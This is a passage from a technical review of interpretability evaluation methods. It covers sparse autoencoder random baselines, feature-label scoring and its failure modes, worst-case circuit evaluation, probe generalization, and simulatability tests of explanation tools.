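A feature's label score depends on which texts activate it, which the encoder determines. In both frozen-decoder versions the encoder trained normally, so their high label scores show that a feature can be easy to label even when its direction is mostly arbitrary, but not that random activity patterns are easy to label. The frozen encoder tests that more directly, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. That is still a lot for random projections. Similarly, human annotators found convincing patterns for random directions in BERT.

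The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point still has a component of length 0.6 that training can aim freely, so it can reach a cosine of 0.6 to a real feature orthogonal to the starting point. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of any direction matching a given feature exactly is below one in $10^{315}$, but a feature might not need an exact match to score well. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which cuts the free component to about 0.31, sparse probing fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681, so most of the performance remained.

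The causal editing results on the other two layers are weak evidence. The score averages two parts, whether the target fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen dictionary had an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained dictionary. Because a failed dictionary and a trained one differ by only about 0.04, we can learn almost nothing about either the frozen baseline or the trained dictionary from their having similar scores.

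Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new autoencoder train all three baselines on the same data and report the gap for each score. Each of their dictionaries took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor, so the check adds roughly 36 hours per design at this scale.

### When the true features are known

The same team also built artificial activations so they could compare the learned features with the true ones. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four autoencoder designs, each with the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

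In the easier version, all 3,200 features were equally common. Three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned one. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the features could be recovered. In the more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. Every design explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction depends mostly on the common features, so a dictionary can achieve it while missing the rest.

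These numbers don't transfer directly to language models, whose features are correlated and may not be simple directions. TopK's advantage also didn't carry over to Gemma, where the gap between frozen and trained versions was about the same for TopK as for other designs. But the experiment shows that high explained variance isn't enough to validate a dictionary, since here it was high and the features were mostly wrong.

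*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested some of the other scores on another artificial model, with 16,384 known features. Sparse probing did fairly well, since among 35 autoencoders, those whose directions better matched the true features generally scored higher. But with 16 features per classifier, nearly every trained dictionary scored above 99% on the simplest tasks, even though their average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another score, which measures how well ablating features removes a bias from a classifier, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin could not test auto-interpretability or causal editing this way, because the artificial features have no meaning that could be put into words.

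He also found that some scores are too noisy to detect small differences. He ran the standard tests five times on one unchanged dictionary and calculated how far apart two single runs must be before the difference is reliable. For probing with one feature, the threshold was 0.035, larger than the 0.029 gap between the trained and frozen-decoder dictionaries in the table. Averaging over three seeds, as Korznikov and colleagues did, lowers that threshold. Still, some of the apparent ties between trained and random dictionaries may come from an insensitive test rather than from uninformative features. A newer version of the probing test uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and has a threshold of 0.004, so it would be better suited to repeating the frozen-decoder comparison.

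### Simpler methods on the same job

A dictionary that beats random ones may still be less useful than a simpler method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025) tested this for probing, under conditions where a ready-made set of concepts should help most: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Probes built on SAE features did better than ordinary methods on some datasets, but not consistently, and adding them to a pool of ordinary methods brought no reliable gain. SAE features also seemed good at exposing spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods achieved similar results.

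The blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers were repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They had wanted the autoencoders to outperform simpler methods, and without the stronger baselines they might have published several of those early results as evidence for the features.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar outcome in March 2025. When they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training set, SAE features did worse than linear probes. Partly because of this, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

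An autoencoder feature can be real and still lose to a probe. The probe is trained on labelled examples to find the best direction for one concept, while the autoencoder's directions were fixed before anyone chose the task, and the autoencoder discards whatever it fails to reconstruct. But if a simple probe does the task equally well, success at the task is no longer a reason to believe in the dictionary. These comparisons also don't test whether the dictionary can find concepts that nobody thought to label, which a probe cannot do.

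The best-known comparison for steering is AxBench, a 2025 benchmark. A language model gives each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*). The final score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. According to Chanin, steering with SAE features did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt, and worse than difference-in-means, which steers along the difference between average activations with and without the concept.

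Part of the problem may be the choice of feature. Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders on three models and found that dictionaries with higher auto-interpretability scores steered only slightly better. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two dictionaries steered better about 65% of the time. They then chose features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's next-word probabilities, which improved steering scores by 53% over the best earlier selection method based on a feature's effect on output. With these features, the correlation between a dictionary's interpretability and its steering performance fell to about zero.

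## Does a feature's label hold beyond the examples that suggested it?

In the comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, auto-interpretability scores barely separated trained dictionaries from partly random ones. Those scores depend on feature labels, which usually come from only the few texts that activate a neuron or feature most strongly. These texts are unusual and make up a tiny share of the data, 0.006% for the top ten in a collection of 164,246 sentences. They don't show what happens at weaker activity, on other kinds of text, or on texts that fit the label but leave the feature inactive, such as "sang" for the past-tense neuron.

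### One neuron, four collections of text

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* is the founding case. Researchers at Google ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each sentence, they took the 768-entry summary vector from BERT's last layer and treated each entry as a neuron. They then listed the ten sentences in each collection that activated a given neuron most.

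On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs, such as a song by Eric Clapton. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most began with dates and described events like an air battle in 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Across the four collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

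The researchers traced this to three causes. The four collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in one need not resemble those in another. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. Finally, some people see patterns more readily than others. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set of sentences, and another found 1.6.

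Some neurons did keep their meaning across text collections. For 915 common words, the researchers checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single collection, but of only 1.9% in all four. By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would pass in one collection and almost none in all four. The researchers concluded that directions with a consistent meaning exist but are hard to identify from the examples that activate them most.

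### Automated labels and scores

People can't read examples for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so in 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 instead. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how GPT-4 wrote a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. OpenAI then tested the labels with simulation scoring, in which GPT-4 uses only the label to predict how active the neuron will be at each token of some excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Most labels scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

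Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed cheaper tests in which the scoring model predicts only whether a feature is active, which matters most for features that are inactive on nearly all text. In detection, the model is given the label and a whole passage and predicts whether the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it is given a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature. The costs below are for 100,000 features with 100 passages each, using Llama 70B as the scorer. The last column gives the rank correlation with human ratings of 81 labels.

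| Score | What the scoring model does | Cost | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Judges whole passages | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Judges marked tokens | $676 | 0.69 |

Detection and fuzzing are most useful together, because a label that names the right words without the context in which they activate the feature can score well on fuzzing but noticeably worse on detection.

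### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose $L$ is the set of texts that fit a label and $A$ is the set of texts on which the feature is active. Two numbers describe how well they match:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|L \cap A|}{|L|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|L \cap A|}{|A|}$$

Precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature. Recall is the share of activating texts that fit the label. A label that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when precision and recall are both high.

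*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) gives an example from OpenAI's earlier project, a neuron that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "the word *stop*" gets a high simulation score for it, even though the label is too broad. Suppose "stop" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus, 50 of them after "don't" or "can't". The label covers every case that activates the neuron, so its recall is 100%, but its precision is 5%. Simulation scoring will rarely detect this problem because it uses the top excerpts, which all contain "don't stop" or "can't stop", and a few random excerpts, which probably don't contain "stop" at all. The label predicts the neuron's activity correctly on both kinds of excerpt.

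EleutherAI, the research group behind the scores that need less compute, describes the opposite mistake, a label that is too narrow. If a feature is active on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't", a label that mentions only "don't" has high precision but low recall.

Gao and colleagues warn that overly broad labels become a bigger problem as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific. Measuring a label's precision requires many texts that fit the label, and having GPT-4 simulate the feature on each was too expensive. They instead used a set of short word patterns with wildcards as each label, which a program can match against text without a language model.

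### How good were the best labels?

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of OpenAI's highest-scoring neuron labels, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. They built two sets of sentences for each label. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the rest.

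Average precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. The neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. When the researchers paired labels with random neurons, F1 was 0.00, so the real labels were informative. But among these 300 neurons, higher simulation scores did not go with higher F1 (correlation −0.1).

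The recall figure may make the labels look slightly worse than they are, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, and a label written from the strongest examples is bound to miss some weak activity. That doesn't explain the low precision, since the neuron did not activate at all on about a third of the texts that fit its label.

They also show that a bad label can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. If one text in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.05%. The label will therefore nearly always score perfectly, even though its precision is 50% on a test with equal numbers of both years.

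The last test checked whether a neuron's label predicts its causal effect. If a neuron stands for years, copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The researchers ran tests like this for years, numbers, verb tense, and the capitals of countries. Single neurons had no effect, so they copied the activations of groups of neurons, choosing those whose labels mentioned the concept and had the highest scores. These groups changed the answers about as often as random groups of the same size, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Groups chosen by how closely their activity tracked the concept changed the answers far more often than either. Some neurons did affect the model's answers, but the labels were little help in finding them.

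### Which scores can detect a bad label?

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines the scores themselves. Its first example is a neuron that is active on pictures of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the right label is "pet". The third score below, intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either or both.

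| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| cat | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| pet | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, the label "animal" has the same recall as "pet", and the labels "dog" and "cat" have the same precision as "pet". The most common human check, in which people look at a neuron's top examples and say whether the label fits, measures only recall. People will therefore accept a label that is too broad, however many of them take part.

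The researchers turned the example into two tests in which a sound score should fall. The missing labels test takes a correct label and randomly removes half of the inputs it covers. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the label covers twice as many. A score passed a test if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons. It had to do so both for real neurons in vision and language models and for simulated neurons that matched a concept exactly.

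Only 5 of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Most of the failures came from rare concepts. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of a million texts and its label matches exactly those texts. If the label also matched 1,000 texts where the feature is inactive, accuracy would fall from 100% to 99.9%, while F1 would fall from 1 to 0.67. Most autoencoder features are at least this rare.

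Simulation scoring also uses correlation, but correlation passed only when the inputs were a random sample. When half the inputs came from the neuron's strongest activations, the score fell for only 60% of real neurons in the extra labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues say this explains how OpenAI's labels could have high simulation scores and low F1. In a separate experiment on neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer, they measured how well each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. Correlation got 0.88 out of 1 with random sampling and 0.66 with the mixed sample.

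Researchers use the mixed sample because it requires fewer texts than a random one. A feature that is active on one text in 10,000 will usually be inactive throughout a random sample of a few hundred. Paulo and colleagues solved that problem by running detection and fuzzing on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. But the "stop" label is still almost as unlikely to fail as before, since few random non-activating passages contain the word. They write that the choice of non-activating examples needs work.

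### How to check a label

The cheapest improvement is to write the label from passages across the feature's whole activation range. Paulo and colleagues showed the labelling model 40 passages per feature, at a cost of about $200 per million features, and sampling those passages from the whole range adds no cost. On more than 500 features, labels written from the top examples alone scored lower on average than labels from the whole range, because they fit weakly activating passages badly. However, labels from the whole range were sometimes too vague to be useful. The passages used for scoring should be different from those used for labelling.

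Researchers can also repeat the labelling on other corpora, as the BERT researchers did, which takes one more pass of the model over new text. The choice of corpus determines which features they can examine. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in 10 million tokens of one web corpus, compared with 1% for a corpus closer to the dictionary's training data.

Neither step includes a search for texts that nearly fit the label, such as "the bus stop" or "please stop" for the "stop" label. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for non-activating sentences that resemble the activating ones. They found that these sentences refute labels more effectively and reveal biases in existing methods.

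Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) make the most extensive use of such near misses in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*. Earlier studies had compared step-by-step reasoning with ordinary text and called the features whose activation differed most "reasoning features". Ma and colleagues took the top 100 such features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate it into ordinary web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, counting small effects. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect.

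The next test covered 248 features that had not responded. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each one detected, then wrote two kinds of counterexample: texts that matched the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that kept the logic but changed the style. The first kind had to activate the feature to at least half its maximum on real reasoning, and the second kind had to keep it below 5%. None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down".

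The result is strong evidence against the claim that these features respond to all reasoning and to nothing else. But the study had no positive control (a feature known to track reasoning), so it's unclear how often the procedure would reject a correct label. With up to ten rounds of attempts per feature, a capable model might find exceptions to almost any short description. The researchers also note that reasoning could be spread over many features, which their tests would not detect.

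Researchers can also test a label by generating text from it and checking whether the feature activates. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, did this for labels on Neuronpedia, a public website of features. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, only 21% of the texts written from the site's default labels activated the feature, compared with 40% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% for labels by a model that the team had trained with activation as the reward. One default label described web development, but a text about HTML buttons did not activate the feature. The trained model's label for the same feature mentioned the programming language Dart, and a text about Dart activated it strongly.

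Some of the trained model's advantage may be an artifact of the test. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests on generated text favour narrow labels, because the generator never produces every kind of text that fits. A label that covers only part of a feature's range can therefore get a perfect score, and the training rewarded labels for scoring well on such tests.

A feature might also stay silent because it is unreliable, even though its label is right. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, note that scores based on labels are hard to separate from the quality of the labelling. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by skipping the label. They gave a language model 15 activating passages per feature and had it write ten similar ones. Of 1,347 features with auto-interpretability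 scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges who didn't know where the texts came from rated 79% of the new texts that didn't activate the feature indistinguishable from its real examples, against 83% for texts that did activate it.

About 6% of highly rated features miss at least half of the texts they should respond to. The true share could be higher, because Tian and colleagues had excluded nearly four fifths of the features they sampled, either for being too rare or for not activating on shortened examples. Still, most features did well, which suggests that many of the failures on Neuronpedia come from the labels. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the examples also made the generated texts less likely to activate the feature.

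These checks are not enough for a label that describes a feature's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation, yet a label based on its inputs got a detection score of only 0.6, where guessing would give about 0.5. Their intervention score amplifies a feature while the model writes, then measures how much more probable a second model rates the label given that text than given normal output. The test needs two generated texts per prompt, and it has to compare features at equal strength, because any feature's effect becomes easy to describe when the feature is amplified strongly enough. Real labels scored higher than randomly assigned ones. The score also had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing, so some features that seem uninterpretable from their inputs have clear effects on the output.

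The reverse also happens. When He and colleagues tested their trained labels at five depths of Gemma-2-9B, the scores for describing what activates a feature stayed above 80% in the late layers, but the scores for describing its effect on the output were lowest there.

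## Does the explanation predict what the model does on new inputs?

An explanation of how a model does a task should predict what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried yet, whereas a feature label only has to predict when a feature is active. How much we learn from testing the explanation's predictions depends on where the new inputs come from.

Suppose a researcher studies 1,000 random strings of brackets and explains how a model matches them. She can then test the explanation on three kinds of new strings. Held-out strings come from the same generator and show whether the explanation fits only the strings she happened to draw. Shifted strings differ in a way she chose, such as deeper nesting, and show whether the explanation relied on something peculiar to the generator. Adversarial strings come from searching for cases where the explanation does badly. They can expose a failure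 that affects one string in 10,000, but a hard enough search will nearly always find something, so it matters how common and far-fetched the failures are.

### Simplified models that match only on familiar data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The models' solution resembled a hand-written algorithm. The first layer computes how deeply each position is nested, and the second attends to the most recent unclosed bracket at the current depth. The models closed distant brackets perfectly on held-out strings and almost perfectly on strings with new arrangements of brackets. On strings nested more deeply than those in training, their accuracy was about 75%.

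To understand a layer like the second one, researchers often reduce its activations to a few dimensions that they can plot. Friedman and colleagues did this with singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a sample of activations varies most. They computed the directions from 1,000 training strings, kept only the top few, and ran the model with its activations simplified in this way. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's on nearly 100% of held-out strings. On new arrangements, its predictions diverged considerably from the original's, which were almost perfect. Anyone relying on the four-dimensional picture would have underestimated how well the model generalizes.

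The method keeps the features that vary most in the sample, which may not be the ones the model's predictions depend on. One of the strongest directions encoded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which separates depth 6 from depth 7 but not from depth 8. No held-out string was longer than 30 brackets, and short strings contain few brackets with the right parity but the wrong depth, so this coarse signal may usually have been enough. The simplification discarded the finer distinctions between depths because they account for less of the variance. Friedman and colleagues note that fitting the simplification to more varied strings might narrow the gap, but weakly represented features could still drop out.

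Another simplification, which put all of the second layer's attention on its top-scoring bracket, made the opposite error. It matched the original model everywhere except on deeper strings, where it did slightly better.

The problem also appeared in four-layer models that the team trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference. The gap was largest where the model had to copy a name from earlier in the function. When one of the heads was simplified, predictions for such names matched the original model's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% of the time in the other languages. These models are small, and each experiment simplified a single component, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown.

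### The inputs that an average hides

A circuit also simplifies the model by leaving out most of it. The best-known circuit, in GPT-2 small, performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model answers "Mary". The researchers who found the circuit described it as a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any that repeat, and output the remaining one.

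Researchers usually judge a circuit by its average agreement with the full model over many such prompts. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the worst cases instead. They tested the IOI circuit and two others. The greater-than circuit completes phrases like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, and the docstring circuit names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function. They replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from another prompt and measured the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities $p$ and the circuit's $q$:

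$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

If the model is almost certain of one name, the divergence is roughly minus the logarithm of the probability the circuit gives that name. A divergence of 0.4 then means the circuit gives the name a probability of about 67%, and a divergence of 7 means less than 0.1%. The table shows the results for a million pairs of prompts per circuit, with the replacement prompts matched to the originals as in the studies that found the circuits.

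| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

For IOI, only one pair in 10,000 had a divergence above 5.34. Even if all of those pairs had a divergence of 8, they would add less than 0.001 to the mean, so the mean would not reveal them. Yet the prompts are ordinary. In one of the worst cases, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The model's top answer is Stephen, but the circuit's is Jacob.

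Kisses and necklaces were common among the worst IOI prompts, and the researchers suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The dataset has only eight objects, though, and basketballs also appear among the worst cases. The greater-than circuit did much better. Its top answer agreed with the model's in all ten of the worst cases, even when the researchers allowed any replacement prompt.

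That harsher test raised the mean for IOI from 0.59 to 5.15, because the replacement prompt could now mention a different place and object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the test because, according to the published explanation, neither the place nor the object should matter. Their argument is fair, but the matched version is enough to show that the circuit sometimes fails on its own task.

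Their search was a large random sample, so it may have missed worse prompts. They calculated that such a test needs 1,049 independent samples for the sample's 99.5th percentile to have a 95% chance of being at or above the true 99th percentile. This result applies only to prompts from the same templates.

Agreement scores can also mislead someone choosing between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that, among circuits of equal size, the one with the higher score sometimes did worse on held-out behaviour, even when the gap between them was large.

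### Probes and features on other datasets

A probe or a feature can be tested by finding it on one dataset and trying it on others. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) did this for answerability, meaning whether a model has what it needs to answer a question. They used 2,000 questions about short passages to train linear probes on Gemma 2's activations and to pick the autoencoder features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions. On held-out questions of the same kind, the probes were right about 90% of the time and the best single features about 80%.

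They then tried four other datasets. At the later of the two layers they tested, the probe and several features did well on equations with a missing variable. The features did badly on yes/no questions. The probe did badly on questions about celebrities, though a few features succeeded there. Combining features raised accuracy on the original dataset but did no better than the best single feature on the others. At the earlier layer, they found good features for several of the other datasets, but their search on the original dataset had not picked those features. The model may represent answerability in several separate ways. If so, "the answerability feature" is too broad a description of any one of them.

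In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, single autoencoder features also generalized worse than logistic regression on the eight shifted datasets, some of which were translations.

Knowing a model's mechanism can help predict its behavior on new inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. For one task, deciding whether a price lies between two bounds, earlier work had located the activations that carry the intermediate results. Huang's team copied these activations from a new prompt into runs on prompts the model had answered correctly. If those runs then produced the expected answer, the team predicted that the model would answer the new prompt correctly. When they changed the currency format, this method's AUROC fell only from 0.907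 to 0.856, while that of an ordinary probe on the last token fell from 0.955 to 0.627. Across five tasks, the copying method did best in eight of ten tests on shifted inputs. Its advantage was smaller on multiple-choice exam questions, where researchers know little about the mechanism.

### Does the explanation help anyone predict?

We can also judge an explanation by giving it to a person or a language model and measuring how much better they predict the explained model's behaviour. The test needs a baseline, because a capable predictor may not need the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. They balanced the test so that half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so always giving the correct label would score 0.5. With only the task description and the class names, the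 predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and adding explanations changed little. Hiding the class names created another shortcut, because the best "explanation" was then one that only revealed which class each anonymous label stood for.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran this kind of test on naturally occurring behaviour, using prompts mostly from real user conversations. They sampled 30 responses to each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged anything surprising and ran experiments to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B gave the range of a function called as randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is 2 to 11. After Claude renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

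Each test question is whether a given edit to the prompt changes the frequency of a given behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The answer comes from the measured frequencies, so it doesn't depend on the investigator's explanation being right. The researchers counted changes of at least 50 points as "yes" and changes of at most 15 as "no", and discarded the rest. They also removed questions with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or effects that didn't replicate. This left 1,294 questions about Gemma.

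A second language model then read the transcript and estimated the probability that the edit mattered, either unaided or with up to five calls to one of three tools. The tools were an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words; and a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. The table gives the AUROC for three predictors.

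| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| + activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| + natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| + sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for a second target model, for the unfiltered questions, and for different numbers of tool calls.

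The tools' outputs may well have been accurate. They usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both. The predictor needed the causal link between them, which the natural-language autoencoder stated for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Its descriptions also made Opus more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on the others.

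The researchers also looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of odd behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. For each case, the models named the cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

The null result is limited evidence against the tools. The same kinds of tools had helped auditors find behaviours planted by fine-tuning, and the predictors could only read activations, since intervening on the model would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. In a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, co-author Sam Marks calls the study a fair test that lowered his opinion of the tools. But he expects interpretability to be most useful where behavioural experiments are hard to run, such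 as finding out whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. In those cases, nobody can check the tools' answers. Until tools do better on questions with known answers, Karvonen and colleagues would treat causal claims based on their outputs as only "suggestive evidence".

### When does a failure count against an explanation?

A correct explanation of a narrow behaviour may fail on inputs outside that behaviour. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the IOI circuit on prompts where both names repeat, for instance by adding "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the John and Mary example. The published algorithm discards repeated names, so it has no name left to output on these prompts. GPT-2 small still favours Mary about 89% of the time. The table gives the difference in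 log probability between the right name and the wrong one, for both the model and the circuit.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the giver's name repeats | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Both names appear twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Right name three times, giver's twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit does better on the new prompts than the model it is meant to describe. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit is tested. The test cuts every path outside the circuit, and the only path left into the heads that detect repeated names starts from the giver's second mention. The circuit therefore always suppresses the giver's name, which happens to be correct. This doesn't show on the original prompts, because only the giver's name repeats there.

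When the team searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found all the same heads, with a few extra connections. So the failure limits the algorithm to prompts with one repeated name, but it doesn't show that the heads were the wrong ones. But the circuit's failure on the necklace prompt counts directly against the explanation, because that prompt has two people and one repeated name, and the algorithm doesn't involve objects.

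When a model's features change on a new input, it also helps to check whether its behavior changed. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) searched for synonyms that would disrupt a model's most active autoencoder features. Changing a single word in GPT-2's input could leave only about 11 of the top 20 features in place, averaged over layers. For Gemma 2 2B, about 17 or 18 remained. But 21% of the single-word changes also altered the model's next-word prediction, so the loss of some features may correctly reflect a change in what the model was doing.

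Researchers can always save a failed explanation by narrowing its range to the inputs where it works, so they should state the range before they test. For the past-tense neuron, the researcher might write that N responds to past-tense verbs in English prose of any genre. A failure on "sang" would then refute her claim, but a failure on Spanish would not. She should also state how much error she will accept and how often. If she allows a divergence above 1 on at most 1% of prompts, she can draw 1,049 prompts from the stated range and check that the sample's 99.5th percentile is below 1. The IOI circuit fails that standard on its own templates, where the 99th percentile of the divergence is 2.49.

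## Does changing the component change the behaviour, and by the route claimed?

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs and still be wrong about the cause. The past-tense neuron N could predict the model's verbs perfectly even if later layers ignored it, so a researcher has to change N to find out whether the model uses it.

A necessity test removes a component's contribution and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. A sufficiency test adds the contribution where it was missing, for instance by patching neuron N's activation from a past-tense story into a present-tense one, and checks whether the verbs change tense. N may be sufficient without being necessary if another neuron carries the same information, and it is necessary but not sufficient if the model needs it together with two attention heads. Neither test identifies what N carries, because an ablation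 can also do general damage.

### Information that is readable but unused

An early necessity test removed a kind of information instead of a component. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from BERT's final activations, then deleted the directions the classifier relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers until one did barely better than guessing the most common class. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, which it had done 94% of the time before any deletion. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

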